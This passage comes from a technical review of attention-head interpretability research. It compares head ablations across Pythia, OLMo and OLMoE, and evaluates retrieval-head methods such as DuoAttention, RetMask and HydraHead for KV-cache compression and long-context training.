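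| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the correct name, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | No clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor sequences | Candidate successor heads, −38, and previous-token heads, −28 | Candidate successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
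| Variable binding | Candidate binding heads, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of these 12 cases share the same main cause at a similar effect size. The indirect-object task gives the clearest support. Removing previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's ability to do the task, but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. Before the removal, all three models preferred the correct name to the other one on almost every prompt, so similar behaviour evidently doesn't require the same heads.

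Variable binding looks like an exception to Xu's conclusion. Previous-token heads are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE. Disabling them lowers accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0% in OLMoE, a loss of about 41% of the original accuracy in each. The models share a Llama-style architecture and similar training data, so they may well have learned similar solutions.

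Accuracy alone also exaggerates the differences between some cases. In OLMo, removing the greater-than heads changed accuracy by less than one point, but it reduced the average margin between correct and incorrect years from 5.0 logits to about 3. The heads contributed to the answer, although the model could still get it right without them.

### Five results of removing a group of heads

Xu sorts the results into five categories, which is more informative than only recording whether a model has a circuit for a task.

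| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Removing the heads does more harm than removing any other group tested, and at least three times as much as random removal | Greater-than heads in Pythia: −69, compared with 0 for random heads |
| Secondary cause | The harm is also at least three times the random average, but another group matters more | Heads attending to the repeated name in Pythia: −33, compared with −4 |
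| Correlate | The heads attend as expected, but the answer seems to be available before they act | Heads attending to the correct name in Pythia: +7 |
| Interferer | Removing the heads improves performance | Candidate binding heads in Pythia: +37 |
| Null | The effect is no larger than that of random heads | Candidate successor heads in OLMoE: −2, compared with −21 |

In the interferer case, the heads' attention pattern was a poor guide to their effect. Xu chose five heads in Pythia that attend to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing any one of them also raised accuracy. The heads attended nearly as much to the wrong city, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. When Xu excluded heads of that kind and chose five others, removing those lowered accuracy to 32.8%.

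The same exclusion failed in OLMo. Most of its heads, including some that the task needs, attend mainly to the first token, and removing the five heads chosen after the exclusion had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends removing each chosen head individually to see whether it helps or harms. Xu acknowledges that the interferer category is based on this one clear case.

A high score can also come from a quirk of the selection rule. For the successor task, Xu ranked heads by how much the last item attends to itself compared with other positions. The top-ranked head in Pythia puts only 7% of its attention on the item itself and 91% on the previous token. It ranked first because little attention was left for the remaining positions.

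### What the successor results can support

Xu's successor results vary more than those for any other task, but so do the controls.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Change without chosen heads | Change without random heads (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

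In Pythia, some random sets of heads slightly improved accuracy, while others lowered it by as much as 73 points, almost twice the effect of the chosen heads. Because at least one of the ten random sets did more harm than the chosen heads, the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18. In OLMo, the chosen heads reduced accuracy to zero, but random heads from the same layer also removed most of it. On average, the chosen heads lowered accuracy 1.8 times as much as random heads in Pythia and 1.4 times as much in OLMo. Both ratios are below the threshold of three that Xu sets for a primary cause, yet the overview lists the heads as the main cause in both models.

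Xu attributes the noisy controls to the first layer's essential processing of the input. This explanation fits OLMo, where all five candidates are in the first layer. OLMo has 16 heads per layer, so each random control set contained five of the other 11, and each of those 11 would appear in nearly half the sets. If a few of them were essential to almost everything the model does, most random sets would include at least one and do severe damage.

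*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified "universal heads" in every Llama model and two of the Qwen models it tested. Most were in the first or second layer, and removing them damaged many unrelated tasks and often made the models repeat themselves. Pythia's candidates include a head in the second layer but none in the first. If that head is similar, it could explain the wide spread in Pythia. Nobody appears to have checked Xu's three models for such heads.

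The results also don't contradict the findings of Gould and colleagues, because Xu chose candidate heads by attention instead of by the original weight test, and so might have missed heads that pass it. To compare the findings directly, researchers would have to apply the weight test to Xu's three models and remove the heads that pass.

Xu's single-author preprint covers one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between models could also appear between two separately trained copies of Pythia 1B. The indirect-object results still give good reason not to assume that heads with the same attention pattern have the same function in another model. The successor results are too noisy to show whether successor heads have the same function across models.

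### Broader heads in a larger model

A model's size may affect how well a label describes a head. Rivière and Trott compared Pythia-14M (24 heads) with Pythia-410M (384 heads) to find out whether the heads linking "lamb" to "marinated" respond to the clarifying word itself or just to its position immediately before the noun.

The first test separated the clarifying word from the ambiguous noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two main heads in the small model still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of", so it was probably following position. The second test used sentences in which a verb settles the meaning, such as "He swung the bat", and neither head handled these reliably. In the larger model, several heads passed both tests.

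The larger model's heads fit a general label such as "disambiguation head" better. Some of this advantage may come from having more heads to choose from, since the best of 384 is likely to pass more tests than the best of 24. The study doesn't test any of the three labels directly, so it is only a conjecture that retrieval or successor heads follow a similar trend.

Removing the attention patterns of the larger model's broader heads had much less effect than disabling the small model's heads in the same way. Rivière and Trott measured how well each model's representations predicted people's judgements of whether a word had related meanings in two sentences. The small model explained 15% of the variation in these judgements, and disabling its chosen heads lowered this by about 3 points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. The larger model explained 52%, but the additional loss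 averaged only about 0.1 points across layers, and there was none in the best-performing layer.

Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, so others can compensate when some are removed. The interventions also covered a smaller share of the larger model, at most six of its 384 heads, compared with one or two of the smaller model's 24. A small effect from removing a few heads in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the label has failed to carry over.

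## Using retrieval heads to save memory and improve long-context models

If only a few heads fetch information from distant text, a model should still answer correctly when all its other heads cannot access that text. This is a practical test of the label "retrieval head", and a model that passes it needs much less memory for long documents.

### The memory each head needs

Each time the model generates a token, its heads need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In Llama 2 7B, each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. One token therefore takes up

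$$2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ MB}$$

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the two 32s are the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 GB of memory, roughly four times the size of the model's weights.

Suppose the 5% of heads that pass the copying test keep the whole text in the cache and every other head keeps only 2,000 tokens. The first group needs 2.6 GB and the second 1.0 GB, so the cache shrinks to about 3.6 GB, a saving of 93%. Existing methods save much less because they keep the whole text for far more than 5% of the heads.

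### Choosing heads by hiding the middle of the text

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attention head as a retrieval head if limiting its attention to the first few and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. The paper calls the other heads streaming heads.

To find them, they give each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its restricted output:

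$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1. The researchers hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text, ask the model to repeat them, and adjust the gates by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05 \sum |\alpha|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the final-layer vectors for the passkey tokens differ from those of the unrestricted model. The second term pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if the head's view of the distant text is worth the penalty. Optimizing the gates on ordinary text worked much worse, because a model can predict most ordinary words from nearby ones.

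This test removes less than an ablation, since a restricted head still outputs whatever it gets from nearby text. It also adjusts all the gates together. If two heads can do the same job, the penalty may close one gate and leave the other open, so a low gate doesn't prove that a head never retrieves.

After training, the heads with the highest gates keep the full cache, and the others keep only the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256. The table shows average scores on the 21 long-text tasks in LongBench. The last column gives the best score from three methods that use the same amount of cache but discard tokens without distinguishing retrieval heads.

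| Model | Cache kept in full | Unrestricted model | DuoAttention | Best token-discarding method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32K version) | 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (1,048K version) | 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 |

If only a quarter of Llama 2 7B's heads kept every token in the cache, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take up about 13 GB instead of 52 GB. The model's weights take up about another 13 GB, which is probably why the largest reduction in total memory that Xiao and colleagues measured was 2.55-fold rather than fourfold. Text generation was up to 2.18 times faster. For Llama 3 8B, the largest memory reduction was 1.67-fold, and generation was up to 1.50 times faster.

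The researchers call the accuracy comparable to full attention on most tasks, but Llama 2's average score fell by three points, or 8%. The losses were mainly on tasks other than finding a passage. Its score fell from 42.1 to 33.1 on summarizing dialogues and from 34.5 to 25.5 on classifying Chinese news, where Llama 3 also lost eight points. On finding the right passage, Llama 2's score fell from 50.9 to 47.3 in English and rose from 37.7 to 40.9 in Chinese. Heads chosen for repeating passkeys may leave out some that summarizing and classifying need.

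Llama 3's gains on two code-completion tasks hide an average loss of about half a point on the other tasks. All three token-discarding methods also improved results on one of the two code tasks, so that gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

### Why the kept share is so much larger than 5%

The shares of 25% and 50% are settings the researchers chose, not measurements of how many heads retrieve. A smaller share might have worked on some tasks, but there are good reasons to expect the share needed to be above 5%. A head can depend on distant text without copying it, like the heads Gema and colleagues found on needle questions with little shared wording. Such a head would score low on copying, but restricting its view would change the output.

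Many newer models also share keys and values between heads. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set, so the model has to keep the whole set if any of the four needs it. If 5% of the heads retrieve and they are scattered at random, the share of sets with at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

Sharing can therefore account for part of the gap, but not for a setting of 50%.

Xiao and colleagues did not compare the gates with the copying score, so their work doesn't show how far the two agree. They compared the gates with two methods that select heads by their attention patterns. In Mistral 7B, the gates preserved passkey retrieval much better, although both approaches used the same passkey data. The main benchmarks have no control that keeps a random quarter of the heads. The closest substitute is a preliminary passkey test in Llama 2 7B, where restricting retrieval heads severely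 damaged accuracy and restricting streaming heads hardly affected it.

The LongBench results are also limited. They support the claim that most heads don't need distant text while the model answers, but not that they can do without it while the model reads the prompt. The model reads a prompt in chunks of 32,000 tokens, and the streaming heads lose access to older text only once a chunk is finished. Llama 2's prompts fit into one chunk, so every head apparently had access to nearly the whole document. The restriction then applied only to the last 50 tokens of the prompt and to the answer.

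This is still useful evidence about copying, which happens during the answer. DuoAttention uses the same heads for every question and token, yet performed about as well as full attention on needle tests. A fixed pool is evidently enough for this kind of copying, even if the active heads change from step to step. But the pool is large, at 256 heads, or 25% of the heads in Llama 2 7B.

If a model still scores well after compression, the kept heads are sufficient for the benchmarks used. This doesn't show that the heads only do retrieval, because compression leaves their entire output intact. A head could copy names from a document and also carry a function vector, and the result would be the same even if only the function vector mattered.

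### Training a model to prefer its undamaged answers

Another practical test is whether knowing the retrieval heads helps researchers improve a model. The method of Ma and Okazaki, called RetMask, has three steps:

1. Make a damaged copy of the model by masking the heads above the copying threshold.
2. Give about 294,000 ordinary user requests to both the intact model and the damaged one.
3. Train the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the damaged one.

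In one example, the prompt is a request for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology and includes the company's address. The intact model repeats the company's name correctly, while the damaged model shortens it to "Chengdu" and also shortens the street name.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. If $y_w$ is the intact model's answer to request $x$, $y_l$ the damaged model's answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original, training minimizes

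$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the ratio of the intact answer's probability to the damaged answer's increases relative to the same ratio in the original model.

Training a model to avoid the mistakes of a damaged model might help no matter which heads are damaged, so the most important control damages an equal number of other heads. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, with prompts of 128,000 tokens. It lists four of the seven task types included in the average.

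| Source of the worse answers | Average | Recall | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4 | 95.1 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 |
| A smaller model | 47.5 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 33.1 |
| Non-retrieval heads masked | 47.2 | 96.7 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.7 | 95.4 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 |

Masking retrieval heads raised the average by 2.3 points, and masking other heads as a control raised it by 0.8, so about a third of the gain doesn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. Summaries improved most, but they improved even more in the control. Re-ranking gives the best evidence for an effect specific to retrieval heads, since it improved by over four points when they were masked and got worse in the control. Ma and Okazaki correctly describe the change in citing sources as a 70% gain, but the score rose by two points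 from a very low start.

The advantage over the control was again about 1.5 points with requests from a different dataset, which is reassuring because each result comes from a single training run. The copying scores of the masked heads rose by an average of 0.051 after training, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the model evidently uses these heads to keep track of names and instructions in short texts too.

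The evidence is much weaker in Qwen3 8B. At 128,000 tokens, the average rose from 44.7 to 45.6, but the control with non-retrieval heads reached 45.5. For a control that masked heads at random, the paper gives 45.9 in one table and 45.4 in another. The task scores listed beside the second number actually average 44.9. So we can't tell whether masking retrieval heads worked better than masking random ones at this length.

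The choice of threshold also favours the method. Ma and Okazaki tried two thresholds for each model on HELMET itself, using a scoring method that used fewer resources, and reported results for the better one. For Qwen3, the gain in this pilot test was 1.2 points with a threshold of 0.05 but only 0.2 with 0.1. The masking controls used the same number of heads, without a separate search.

The RetMask paper suggests that the method helps most when a few heads do most of the copying, because the other heads are then less able to compensate for the masked ones. This is plausible, but the paper tests only four models, and one of them writes out its reasoning before answering, so its copying scores aren't comparable with the rest.

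### Replacing most heads with a cheaper kind of attention

DuoAttention's streaming heads discard old text. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, instead give the less important heads linear attention, which compresses the text into a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, the table $S$ changes with each token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

If each key and value has 128 numbers, the table has 16,384, as many as the head's KV cache stores for 64 tokens. The head can use this table however long the text gets, but details of individual tokens get mixed together, so it makes sense to keep full attention for the heads that have to recover exact words.

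To find those heads in Qwen3 1.7B, the researchers write pairs of needle prompts that differ only in the answer, such as one number in place of another. They patch a head's output from the changed prompt $x'$ into the original prompt $x$ and calculate

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{m(x) - m(x\ \text{with the head patched})}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the other answer. If $m$ is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the changed one, a patch that lowers it from 6 to 5.4 gives the head a score of 0.05. A second round of patching finds heads that matter by supplying information to the first group.

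Only 29 of the model's 448 heads, or 6.5%, had an average score of at least 0.01. Needle accuracy collapsed when the researchers patched the few highest-ranked heads together, but it fell far less when they patched random heads.

Tan and colleagues warn that the score underestimates a head if backup heads can replace it. They reduce this self-repair by fixing the outputs of later attention heads during patching, but later MLPs can still respond, so they trust the set of top heads more than the exact ranking.

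They then kept full attention in 25% of the heads, converted the rest and retrained the model. To test the selection, they compared several ways of choosing the 25%. The table shows accuracy on needle tests. "Short" means 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and "long" means 64,000 to 256,000, beyond the original model's limit.

| How they chose the heads | One needle, short | One needle, long | Several needles, short | Several needles, long |
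|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| At random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 | 17.4 |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 16.0 |
| Highest-ranked in the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |

Choosing the highest-ranked heads in the whole model clearly worked best. But when every layer had to keep the same share of full-attention heads, the highest-ranked heads beat random ones on short texts and only matched them on long texts. Much of the advantage on long texts may come from giving some layers more full-attention heads than others, rather than from finding the right heads within a layer. The comparison doesn't include a test that would separate these explanations, which is to pick heads at random while keeping the same number in each layer as the best selection.

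The researchers also ranked the heads with needle tests of the same kind, so these results don't show how well the selection works for other long-text tasks.

When only 10% of the heads were kept, accuracy with one needle in long texts fell from 81.7 to 60.6. If the 29 critical heads did all the retrieval, 10% should have been enough, since that leaves room for about 45 heads. Accuracy fell less, from 83.9 to 72.7, when every layer had to keep at least one full-attention head. Tan and colleagues suggest that their ranking may be incomplete or that the retraining may not preserve the model's abilities under such strong compression. If the ranking is incomplete, backup heads that scored low could be part of the reason.

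After training on 15 billion tokens, the final model scored 94.5% with one needle at 256,000 tokens. The original model scored 40.2% with a standard method for extending its context. The choice of heads doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed how the model encodes word positions. In an earlier version with a fixed, unranked choice of heads, changing the position encoding of the full-attention heads alone raised long-text accuracy from 3.0% to 40.6%.

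The final model's accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 69.5% to 52.8%. The new training data may be partly responsible, but arithmetic problems may also depend on some heads that seem replaceable on needle tests.
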